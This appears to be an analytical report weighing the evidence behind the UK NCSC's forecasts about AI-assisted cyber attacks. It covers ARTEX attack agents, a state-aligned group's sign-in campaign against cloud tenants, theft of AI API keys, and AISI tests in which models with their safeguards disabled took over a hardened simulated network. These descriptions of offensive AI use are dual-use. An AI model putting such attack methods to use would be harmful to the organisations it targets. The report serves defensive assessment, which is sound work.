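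The best-known figures come from Microsoft. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the hackers made 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute and managed to "reach" over 2,250 tenants, which are organisations' own sections of Microsoft's cloud. "Reach" could mean getting in or only trying to, and two versions of the FBI's alert differ on this. The PDF refers to a compromise that "enabled access" to the 2,250 tenants, while the text in *FBI warning* (Salina Post, 2026), published six days after the alert, refers to "attempted sign-ins".

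The figure of 2,250 almost certainly counts organisations where the group attempted to sign in. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, quotes Microsoft as saying that most of the targeting failed, so the number of successful break-ins must be well below 2,250. The result is still serious, because Microsoft also says the group gained lasting, privileged access at "many organizations".

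The rate of 2,900 attempts a minute is also fairly weak evidence of what AI contributed, because it comes to little more than one attempt per tenant per minute, and ordinary scripts have been able to try passwords that fast for decades. AI is more useful after a sign-in works, when the attacker has to find out what the account can do and how to use it to reach something valuable. A person used to have to do that work for each victim.

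Microsoft's better evidence is that several Storm-0940 intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Even this is hard to interpret without knowing how long the group used to take. These were also probably the fastest cases, and the average may have been much longer.

Burke (2026), in *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI*, quotes Microsoft as saying that another advantage of agents is that they can work on weekends and holidays and try several routes at once. Microsoft also said that agents let attackers scale operations "exponentially", but its published numbers don't demonstrate this. Storm-0940 presumably chose the targets and decided what to steal. It is less clear who gained control of the backup application, which was the decisive step in the ConnectWise attack. IntelFusions says that ARTEX was used against the tenants after that step.

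Microsoft runs the cloud service that the hackers attacked, so it could see the sign-ins. Its attribution to China is a separate claim, because sign-in records don't show who employs the hackers. Microsoft calls the group "aligned" with the Chinese state, while the title of Greig's article uses the stronger term "Chinese state hacker". An aligned group could be a contractor of the kind that the UK sanctioned in December 2025.

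An earlier case, which falls within the review year, is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its own model, Claude. Because Anthropic runs the model, it could read the hackers' requests and Claude's answers, but it had to infer much of what happened on the victims' networks. Microsoft, by contrast, could see the break-ins but had to infer how the AI was directing them. Together the two cases make it hard to doubt that some Chinese espionage groups use AI for more than drafting emails. They don't show how common this is, or how many of the victims were British.

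### Russia: malware that asks a model for help

Investigators have found Russian malware that queries a language model while running on a victim's computer and uses the reply to determine its next action. ARTEX uses AI differently, because its agents run on the attacker's side.

The method is attractive to attackers because antivirus programs often recognise malware by its code, and a program that fetches its instructions from a model contains less incriminating code. But the program has to contact the model over the internet, so defenders can look for that connection and whoever runs the model can cut it off. The model also adds fairly little if it only supplies commands that the programmer could have written in advance.

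The other Russian example is LazyWiper, the badly written script from the attacks in Poland. In both examples AI helped produce commands or code, while people planned the operation and got into the network. Neither is comparable to agents working through hundreds of organisations.

Storm-0940 is the only state-aligned group to which investigators have publicly attributed attacks using ARTEX. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that both criminals and states have used the tool heavily, and China need not be the only state involved. Russian groups may well be using ARTEX or something like it, but any claim that they are would be a guess.

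### Criminals: stolen data and stolen AI accounts

Criminals seem to have used ARTEX in more varied ways. The FBI says financially motivated hackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people in attacks on South Korean financial institutions. Greig reports that similar attacks on Japanese institutions caused a national scandal in Japan too.

On the same day as the FBI alert, Amazon's cloud division reported that several groups with links to China had used ARTEX to steal the digital keys that companies use to pay for AI models. The groups then ran their agents on the stolen accounts to look for more keys, so the victims were paying for the next round of thefts. Another campaign used live deepfake video to try to fool the identity checks that cryptocurrency exchanges run on new customers.

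Amazon calls the groups "Chinese-nexus", a much vaguer term than Microsoft's "state-aligned" because a nexus can be a language, a location or a set of shared tools. The campaigns seem to have an ordinary criminal purpose, so they are better evidence about criminals than about the Chinese government.

Running agents around the clock against hundreds of companies takes a lot of computing, and stolen keys also cut an attacker's bill for it to almost nothing. The NCSC blames the spread of these attacks largely on free frameworks combined with either cheap open models or access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers.

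Before ARTEX came out, AI companies had already documented criminals using their models for extortion. Sophos' *AI Is Compressing Cyberattack Timelines and Targeting Ungoverned AI Identities* (2026), published in July, found that attackers were using AI to cut the time an attack takes from weeks to days. It also found more attacks that begin with a stolen identity, which agrees with the company's ransomware survey. According to Sophos' John Peterson, attackers still need to get in, move around and take the data out, but they now do it faster.

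ThreatRoundup reports that people still pick the targets and supervise the agents. Someone also has to turn the stolen data into money, by selling it or negotiating with the company it was taken from, and nothing in the FBI's description of ARTEX suggests that ARTEX does this.

### The European Commission attack

The European Commission has confirmed an AI-assisted attack on it without naming a culprit. It detected the first signs on 22 October 2026, according to *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier called the attack an "AI-generated cyber campaign". He didn't identify the AI tool, but POLITICO reported that CERT-EU, the cyber security team for EU institutions, had recognised it as ARTEX.

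The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and other staff services for more than ten days. The Commission caused some of this disruption by taking several services offline as a precaution. On 19 November Regnier said that investigators had found no evidence of a breach affecting Commission staff broadly. Five days later Kovacs (2026) reported in *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation* that the attackers had exposed the names and email addresses of people using EU Academy, a Commission website, and that the Commission had suspended access to it.

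Regnier knew of no ransom demand, which fits espionage but also fits a criminal who was interrupted or found nothing worth selling. Before ARTEX, investigators could sometimes identify a state's hackers by their tools. If state hackers and criminals download the same framework and connect it to the same Chinese model, their attacks will look alike until one of them uses or sells what they stole.

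### Why reports increased after September

Most of the detailed evidence about AI agents is later than the period of the NCSC's review:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | ARTEX appears on GitHub |
| August | Earliest malicious use of it known to the FBI |
| 31 August | The review's period ends |
| September | Storm-0940 is using ARTEX; the NCSC's "marked rise" begins |
| 8 October | The developer withdraws ARTEX |
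| 22 October | The European Commission detects an attack |
| 3 November | The NCSC publishes the review |
| 24 November | The NCSC reports the "marked rise" |

The 80 nationally significant incidents can therefore include very little activity by ARTEX, if any.

According to Martin, when the review was launched on 3 November, experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the growing number of known software flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both can be true, because attackers who switch from manual work to agents would raise the number of AI-assisted attacks without raising the total. Many of the new attacks also rely on stolen passwords and badly configured systems, which don't count as exploiting software flaws. The NCSC may also have learned more in those three weeks.

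Part of the rise may come from better detection, because ARTEX is easy to notice. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, reports that the word "artex" can appear in file names or in the labels that an attacker's software sends to a server, and that the agents cause sudden bursts of traffic. Someone who used a chatbot to plan a break-in in 2025 left none of these traces. The NCSC calls frameworks like ARTEX noisy and warns that later ones may not be.

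Even so, detection is unlikely to explain everything. Criminals would probably be quick to adopt a free tool that does hours of tedious work for a few dollars, and the thousands of control panels that appeared after the takedown suggest that many people did adopt it.

### How reliable the companies' reports are

Much of this evidence comes from companies that sell AI, security products or both. Their reports have three weaknesses, and the ARTEX cases show how much each matters.

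Anthropic and OpenAI can only study misuse of their own models. Attackers' copies of ARTEX mostly used DeepSeek, so the American companies would miss most of that activity even if they monitored their own customers perfectly. When an attacker runs an open model on a private machine, there may be nobody monitoring it. Attackers who use stolen keys look like paying customers to the model's owner. Threat reports by AI companies are therefore good evidence that a kind of misuse happens, but not of how common it is.

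Outsiders can't examine a hacker's conversation with a commercial model unless the company publishes it, and companies have fair reasons not to publish hacking instructions. Attacks on real networks are easier to check. On 5 December the FBI released 102 internet addresses connected with AI-driven attacks, along with signs of ARTEX that organisations can look for in their records. It warned that cloud providers reassign addresses, so a match on an old one proves little. But the FBI didn't name any victims or, as ThreatRoundup notes, say how many incidents there were.

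**Commercial interest.** A security company sells more when customers are worried. An AI company that exposes misuse shows that it is vigilant, but it also advertises how capable its model is. The companies don't claim that AI has invented new kinds of attack, and Sophos (2026) describes evidence of entirely new types as "limited rather than absent". These statements don't really go against the companies' interests, because the message that attacks are familiar and much faster is a very good one for a company selling rapid detection and response.

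Some of these sources agree because they rely on the same investigation. The FBI's alert repeats the figures of three hours and 2,250 tenants, but a footnote credits both to the same outside source, evidently Microsoft. News articles that quote the FBI are also repeating Microsoft's findings, so neither the alert nor the articles independently confirm them.

Other confirmation is more independent. The NCSC described incidents that organisations had reported to it. The American cyber security agency, CISA, said it had responded to incidents at federal, state, local and infrastructure organisations, according to ThreatRoundup. The European Commission confirmed an attack that embarrassed it, after the press had found out. The developer of ARTEX acknowledged that attackers had abused the tool but denied responsibility for their crimes. None of these sources has an obvious reason to help Microsoft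 sell software, although the NCSC and the FBI want organisations to spend more on security.

The evidence that attackers now use AI agents in real intrusions is therefore solid. The claims about speed are plausible but depend heavily on whether Microsoft and Sophos chose representative cases. Attributions to the Chinese state are the hardest claims for outsiders to check, as they were before attackers used AI.

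### China, Russia and criminals compared

Of the three, China has the strongest public record of state-linked hackers using AI on a large scale. Storm-0940 ran agents against hundreds of organisations, and both Microsoft and Anthropic have described Chinese operations in which AI did much more than write text. This fits the NCSC's ranking of China, but it may also partly reflect where the evidence comes from. American companies can easily see attacks on their own cloud services and models, and Chinese espionage groups target those companies' customers.

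Criminals have the widest range of documented uses of AI, including data theft, identity fraud and theft of AI accounts. They probably account for most AI-assisted attacks, since there are far more of them than state hackers and the tools are free, but nobody has published a count. So far the known cases have done much less damage than the attack on JLR.

The evidence of AI use is thinnest for Russia, consisting of malware that queries a model and a clumsy script. Russian hackers did their most alarming work, in Poland, using default passwords. Russian agencies may use AI less, or they may use it in ways that investigators can't see, such as translating stolen documents on their own computers. Their targets are also often in Ukraine, where American cloud companies may see less of what attackers do. The small number of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that Russia is behind in using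 AI.

The differences between China, Russia and cybercriminals may also matter less than they did a year ago. A small gang can now use the same agents and models as Storm-0940. It would still struggle to take over a supplier like ConnectWise, whose application could give it access to thousands of organisations at once.

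## The forecast to 2028 and the evidence for it

The NCSC expects that by 2028 someone will have attacked British infrastructure with ransomware that uses AI, and that Chinese and Russian hackers will use AI routinely. Tests published since the review show that AI can already do much of the work such attacks need. There is less evidence that attacks will multiply, and the ransomware forecast is worded so loosely that it could come true even if little changes.

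### The wording of the forecasts

The first three forecasts in this table come from the review. The fourth comes from a government answer to Parliament on 8 July 2026, and EconoTimes' *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure* (2026) rightly treats it as separate.

| Forecast | NCSC's phrase | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on UK CNI by 2028 | highly likely | 80% to 90% |
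| China, Russia and other states routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028 | highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| AI acts as a force multiplier | almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |
| Attackers use AI against known flaws in old CNI technology by 2028 | highly likely | 80% to 90% |

The second forecast, as Constantin quotes it, is that states "will routinely use AI cyber to achieve their geopolitical goals". It is the safest of the four forecasts because tools such as ARTEX are already force multipliers, the military term for anything that lets the same people achieve more.

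The wording of the fourth forecast became stronger within weeks. RUSI and Computer Weekly, reporting on Horne's June lecture, both used the weaker word "likely", which means a 55% to 75% chance. Their sentences are nearly identical and probably come from the NCSC. Either the NCSC raised its estimate before the July answer, or someone used the yardstick's terms carelessly.

"By 2028" is also unclear. EconoTimes takes it to mean before 2028, which allows about 14 months from the review's publication. The headline on the NCSC press release has "within two years", and many readers will assume the end of 2028, about 26 months away. If the chance of such an attack is the same every month and the overall chance reaches 85% after 26 months, the chance within the first 14 months is 1 − 0.15^(14/26), or about 64%, which is only "likely" on the yardstick. If the monthly risk instead grows as AI improves,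 with the same 85% overall, the 14-month figure is lower.

A gang that locked a water company's office computers would fulfil the ransomware forecast even if the water kept running. Horne warned at the launch that executives may have to explain why "lights aren't on", but that would be a much worse event, and neither Martin nor ABC News reports a probability for it. Criminals already attack organisations of this kind, such as the health service supplier Synnovis in 2024, so the main uncertainty is whether they will use AI-powered malware.

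Some coverage described a bigger event than the NCSC did. Euronews' *UK likely to face AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028* (2026) left ransomware out of its headline, so any attack using AI would count. Woollacott (2026), in *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, wrote that UK infrastructure would probably suffer repeated AI-powered attacks from Russia, China and other hostile states. This merges two NCSC forecasts, one of a ransomware attack by an unnamed attacker and the other of routine AI use by states. The NCSC did not predict repeated state attacks on British infrastructure. Both outlets also wrote "likely" where the NCSC had "highly likely", which made the event sound less probable.

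### "Tech on the cheap"

The NCSC's argument for expecting more attacks has four steps:

1. Organisations leave old flaws in place.
2. AI lets attackers find and exploit these flaws faster, and in more places at once.
3. Defenders have less time to repair a flaw before someone uses it.
4. Attacks increase, mostly through methods that already work.

On the first step, Horne's best-known line from the launch was "For decades, we have collectively got away with doing tech on the cheap." He was referring to organisations that keep obsolete systems running or delay upgrades to save money. They usually got away with it because a flaw in a forgotten server does no harm until an attacker notices it, and skilled attackers had too little time to look everywhere. If attackers can use AI to search everywhere with little effort, organisations lose that protection even though their own systems have not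 changed.

The NCSC calls the accumulated problem technical debt, which its *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* defines as a backlog of technical issues that builds up when organisations put short-term gains ahead of resilience. The comparison with debt is apt because the organisation saves money now and pays later, possibly at a bad moment. It is imperfect because much of the harm from a cyber attack falls on customers and suppliers who had no say in that choice.

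Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, wrote in 2025 that the industry knows how to build secure products but lacks the commercial incentives to do so. This may explain why warnings alone have achieved little. According to Martin, the government has since announced that it will consult on making technology companies liable for breaches that their insecure products cause.

Flaws remain partly because of cost-cutting, but infrastructure operators also have a rational reason to delay patching, says Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs. *UK warns AI-powered ransomware will likely target critical infrastructure by 2028* (The IT Nerd, 2026) quotes him. A patch that disables a controller at a water treatment works causes the kind of outage the operator is trying to prevent. Public sector employers struggle to afford the few people who know which pumps can safely stop for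 five minutes. Krell's company sells security services, but his point holds regardless. It doesn't excuse keeping factory-set passwords, which are usually cheap and safe to change and which got the attackers in Poland a long way.

### What models can do in simulated attacks

The best evidence for the second step comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models by having them attack simulated company networks called "cyber ranges". In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. On 1 December it published results from a much harder range in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

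The Zero Energy cyber range represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and that the NCSC helped to review its security design. The range contains three separately managed Windows networks, for the company's general business, its administrators and its researchers. Its defences include a dedicated computer for administrators and software that monitors individual machines for malicious activity. AISI planted a way into its earlier ranges, but not into this one.

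Each model started on a machine that could reach the network but had no login details for it. Its goal was to take control of the research network by recovering the administrator's password in its stored, scrambled form. AISI gave the models this objective and no further instructions. The results, from Zorz and KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, were as follows:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
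|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an infrastructure problem. OpenAI released all three models between July and November 2026, so the model that always failed and the one that always succeeded came out about four months apart at most. AISI had spent five months building the range.

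*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the time of the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took nearly three times as long, which is still quick for an attack on a network with no known way in.

Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence about this network. If the model's true success rate were below about 78%, the chance of twelve straight successes would be under 5%. The result is weaker evidence about other networks, because the model may have used the same route into Zero Energy every time.

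The models' methods may matter more than their success rate. AISI says the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges. A program that only tried known attacks would have failed wherever the defenders had fixed the known vulnerabilities.

The range was easier to attack than a well-run company's network. Nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest patches. A configuration mistake also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended.

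In other respects many real companies would be easier to attack. Zero Energy had no employees to deceive and no accumulation of old systems. The lack of old systems matters more to Horne's argument, because a company that had underinvested in technology for decades would have given the models easier routes of attack. AISI also calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" and notes that a better setup, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

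The test covered an office-style network rather than pumps or turbines, which limits what it shows about sabotage more than what it shows about ransomware. Jaguar Land Rover's factories, for example, stopped because the company had to shut down its computer systems, and nobody has suggested that hackers took over the machinery.

#### When attackers will have similar models

AISI had disabled the safeguards meant to stop the public versions of these models from helping with attacks. Criminals can't buy the models from OpenAI without these safeguards, but they can download open models and remove many of the restrictions, or steal access to commercial ones.

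How soon the test matters to British companies therefore depends largely on how far open models lag behind. KBY Technologies reports an estimate of four to six months, based on AISI's work, and says the NCSC thinks comparable capability will likely reach open models during 2027. Counting from GPT-6.2 Astra's release in November 2026, that would be between March and May 2027. Even if the estimate is a year too short, attackers would have such models before the end of 2028. AISI and its American counterpart are already watching for this. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which they published in July, includes a test of whether that Chinese model can turn a given vulnerability into a working attack.

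The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results the day they came out, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. As KBY Technologies quotes it, the NCSC warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, especially those that don't meet basic security standards. "Possible" isn't on the probability yardstick, so this judgement is vaguer than the review's forecasts. It is also about the present, whereas the review's most alarming statements about AI were about 2028.

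### Flaws that AI finds in real software

AI is already helping people find flaws in real software. In late October 2026, governments and companies rushed to install security updates after researchers used AI to help find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. According to ABC News, the flaws could in theory let an attacker take control of a web server remotely without a password. ABC News doesn't report any attacks that used them.

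Anyone can inspect PHP's code for free, and programmers have been reading it for decades. Finding two critical flaws in it suggests that less popular software contains many more. Every organisation that runs an affected website also now has urgent work to do.

At the launch, Horne gave examples consistent with the forecast, such as more than a thousand Linux patches in one month. Martin reports that Horne said AI lets people find and fix flaws "faster than ever".

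Discovering more flaws doesn't necessarily lead to more attacks, and experts had seen no matching rise in exploitation when the review came out. Criminals could use many more flaws without attacking more organisations, such as by switching to a new flaw whenever victims patch the old one. Horne's examples therefore support the claim that attackers have more flaws to try on unpatched systems, but they are only weak evidence that attacks are increasing.

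The discoveries also create work for defenders, because each organisation has to identify which flaws affect the software it runs and which of those are urgent.

The most useful measurement for the third step would be the time between the publication of a flaw and the first attack that uses it, which counts of patched flaws don't show. The NCSC evidently thinks this time is getting very short, because after the Zero Energy results it told organisations to patch internet-facing systems "within hours (rather than days)". The fourth step has the least support so far. The NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks after September, but it hasn't published figures showing that attacks increased overall.

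### Whether AI will mainly speed up old methods

The review predicts that attackers will use AI more to improve existing techniques than to find new vulnerabilities. However, the PHP flaws, which ABC News described in the same story as that prediction, were new.

The two are compatible if one separates what AI can do from what attackers will choose to do with it. Looking for new flaws takes effort, and many criminals don't need any. Joshua Marpet of the security company Finite State, whom The IT Nerd also quotes, put the cost of a new flaw at $10,000, and compared it with spending 20 minutes and no money on an AI-written email that gets someone to click a link. His figures are illustrative, but the comparison explains why a gang might leave the search for new flaws to others.

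An attacker can also use a new flaw without using a new method. Someone who exploits one of the PHP flaws still breaks in through a public website, one of the four familiar ways in. Horne could therefore have been right that AI had not "invented new ways to attack us" even if AI had found every flaw that attackers used that month.

However, the judgement may not last until 2028. The models that solved Zero Energy worked out new techniques because the familiar ones were not enough, at a median cost of a few hundred dollars or less. If attackers can do the same, using new flaws will no longer be much more expensive than using known ones. That would also weaken the NCSC's main advice, which is to patch quickly, because patches only fix flaws that the software's developer knows about. Against a flaw that only the attacker has found, an organisation would have to notice the intruder or limit how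 far one break-in can spread.

### What counts as AI-powered malware

The ransomware forecast depends on the phrase "AI-powered malware", which Martin and EconoTimes both repeat without a definition. It could mean at least three things:

- **Malware that a model helped to write.** LazyWiper, the clumsy script from the attacks in Poland, would qualify. By 2028 most programmers will presumably use AI, criminals included, so almost any new ransomware would qualify too.
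- **Malware that consults a model while it runs.** Investigators have found Russian malware that does this. It is a much narrower category, and ransomware has little need of it, since locking files is a simple task.
- **Malware that AI agents deliver.** Agents could break into a network, find the important machines and install the ransomware. This would matter most to victims, but the ransomware itself could be an ordinary program from 2023, so the phrase fits it rather badly.

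On the first meaning, the forecast is almost certain to come true and may already have done so. The NCSC didn't write "almost certain", which is weak evidence that it meant something narrower. But it may have chosen more cautious wording because the attack also has to be ransomware and hit infrastructure in the UK.

The loose wording also makes the forecast hard to check. Investigators can rarely tell whether a criminal used a model to write a program. In 2028 the NCSC might cite a single ransomware sample with comments that look AI-written as evidence that it was right, and a sceptic could equally say that nobody had proved anything. A forecast about results would be more useful, such as one that AI agents will carry out most of an attack that stops an essential service for at least a day. The NCSC would probably consider that less likely.

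"Routinely" causes a similar problem in the forecast about states. The forecast may already be true for China, given that Storm-0940 ran agents against hundreds of organisations. The public evidence about Russia is much thinner, so Russia is where the forecast could fail. But a Russian intelligence officer who translated stolen documents with a chatbot every morning would be using AI routinely in cyber operations. Darin Fredde of Ridge Security warned in The IT Nerd's article against confusing AI-assisted attacks with fully autonomous ones, and the NCSC's forecasts cover both.

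### Defenders have the same tools

The strongest reason to doubt a large rise in successful attacks is that defenders can use AI too. According to Martin, the NCSC expects defenders to keep the "structural advantage" because they own or operate the systems, can monitor and change them, and can decide what counts as normal behaviour.

In Zero Energy, the models had to explore a network they had never seen, and half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took more than 15 hours. A real company could have had someone watching during that time, and the NCSC thinks such attacks would probably be detectable. The company could also run a similar model against itself first, with full knowledge of its own network, for a few hundred dollars, though the low price helps attackers too.

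The government has tried this on its own systems through Project DROMOS, which began as a planned four-week pilot. It then extended the project to live systems and found "hundreds of potential security issues, including critical vulnerabilities". This is good evidence that the method finds problems, but some of the potential issues may turn out to be harmless, and the others still have to be fixed. Under the Cyber Shield plan, the NCSC will provide a platform and threat intelligence, while security companies and open-source developers build AI agents to work inside organisations. The agents will at first concentrate on detecting and blocking attacks.

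Krell is right that repair is likely to be the bottleneck, but he overstates the case when he argues that the government is spending on the wrong problem because "discovery was never the hard part". Nobody can fix a flaw they don't know about. When PHP's developers fix a flaw, they fix it for everyone, but each organisation still has to install the update. Obsolete products may get no update, so AI can find flaws in them that nobody will repair. Horne's complaint was about these systems, and the defender's only good options are to disconnect or replace them.

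Defenders' access to advanced AI is another limit. According to EconoTimes, the cyber security professor Alan Woodward thinks defenders could use it to repair their systems, but warns that if they can't get it, "the bad guys will beat them to it." A large bank will probably manage, but a small water company may have neither the staff nor the money, even if the model itself costs little.

Defenders also have a chance to recover from ransomware after a break-in. Krell recommends backups that an attacker can't alter or delete, so that a victim can rebuild its systems without paying the ransom. These backups don't prevent data theft, and rebuilding can take weeks, but they would make an attack much less damaging, whether or not AI carried it out. The NCSC says the defenders' advantage "is not a given" and depends on investment. This seems right, so the NCSC's forecast of attacks and its confidence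 in defenders can both prove correct, with well-run organisations coping while others suffer more.

### How the NCSC's earlier forecasts turned out

The NCSC has published two earlier assessments of AI and cyber attacks. In January 2024 it judged that over the next two years AI would "almost certainly increase the volume and heighten the impact of cyber attacks". In the accompanying press release, it emphasised a growing global threat from ransomware.

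The NCSC's figures don't settle whether this forecast was right. Reports of attacks were slightly lower in 2025–26 than in 2023–24. Nationally significant incidents more than doubled in 2024–25, then fell below their earlier level. But the forecast was about AI's effect on attacks, not the total number, so AI could have added attacks while something else reduced them. It is hard to think of a total that would have proved the forecast wrong. In December 2024 the NCSC described criminals' use of AI by repeating the forecast almost word for word, without an independent measurement to support it.

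Other judgements from January 2024 are easier to check. The NCSC expected the threat up to 2025 to come from improvements to existing techniques, and this was broadly correct. It also thought that the more sophisticated uses of AI were highly likely to remain restricted to attackers with certain advantages, including good training data. That reasoning has proved less accurate, because the attackers in the best-documented cases used models that AI companies had already trained, so they didn't need training data. ARTEX, which made agents available to almost anyone, appeared in July 2026, after the forecast's period had ended. The NCSC was therefore not wrong about the dates, but someone who relied on its reasoning would have expected these uses to remain restricted for longer than they did.

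The second assessment, published in May 2025, looked ahead to 2027. The NCSC expected more efficient intrusions to make attacks more frequent and more intense. According to Tech Monitor, it also expected AI to make attackers better at exploiting known flaws and to shorten the already brief time between a flaw's disclosure and its use in attacks. Pat McFadden, the minister who presented the assessment, said the government was declassifying intelligence to publish it.

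This forecast looks accurate so far, with a year left to run. Attackers use AI agents to search for known weaknesses, and the NCSC reported the marked rise 18 months after the forecast. An NCSC press release from the same day also predicted a growing divide between organisations that keep up with AI-enabled threats and those that don't. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured the divide.

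The NCSC has clearly had to bring its forecasts forward. Both early assessments looked about two years ahead, but in June 2026 it joined its Five Eyes partners in warning that "the timeline is not years, it is months". In December it told organisations that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. This presumably applies to much of the NCSC's own analysis from that period.

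A handful of forecasts is too few to show whether events that the NCSC calls "highly likely" happen 80 to 90% of the time. But so far it has been right about the direction and, if anything, has underestimated how quickly ordinary attackers would get powerful tools. The AI capability behind the 2028 forecasts will therefore probably arrive early. It will be harder to tell whether it leads to more harm unless the NCSC starts publishing how many of its incidents involved AI.
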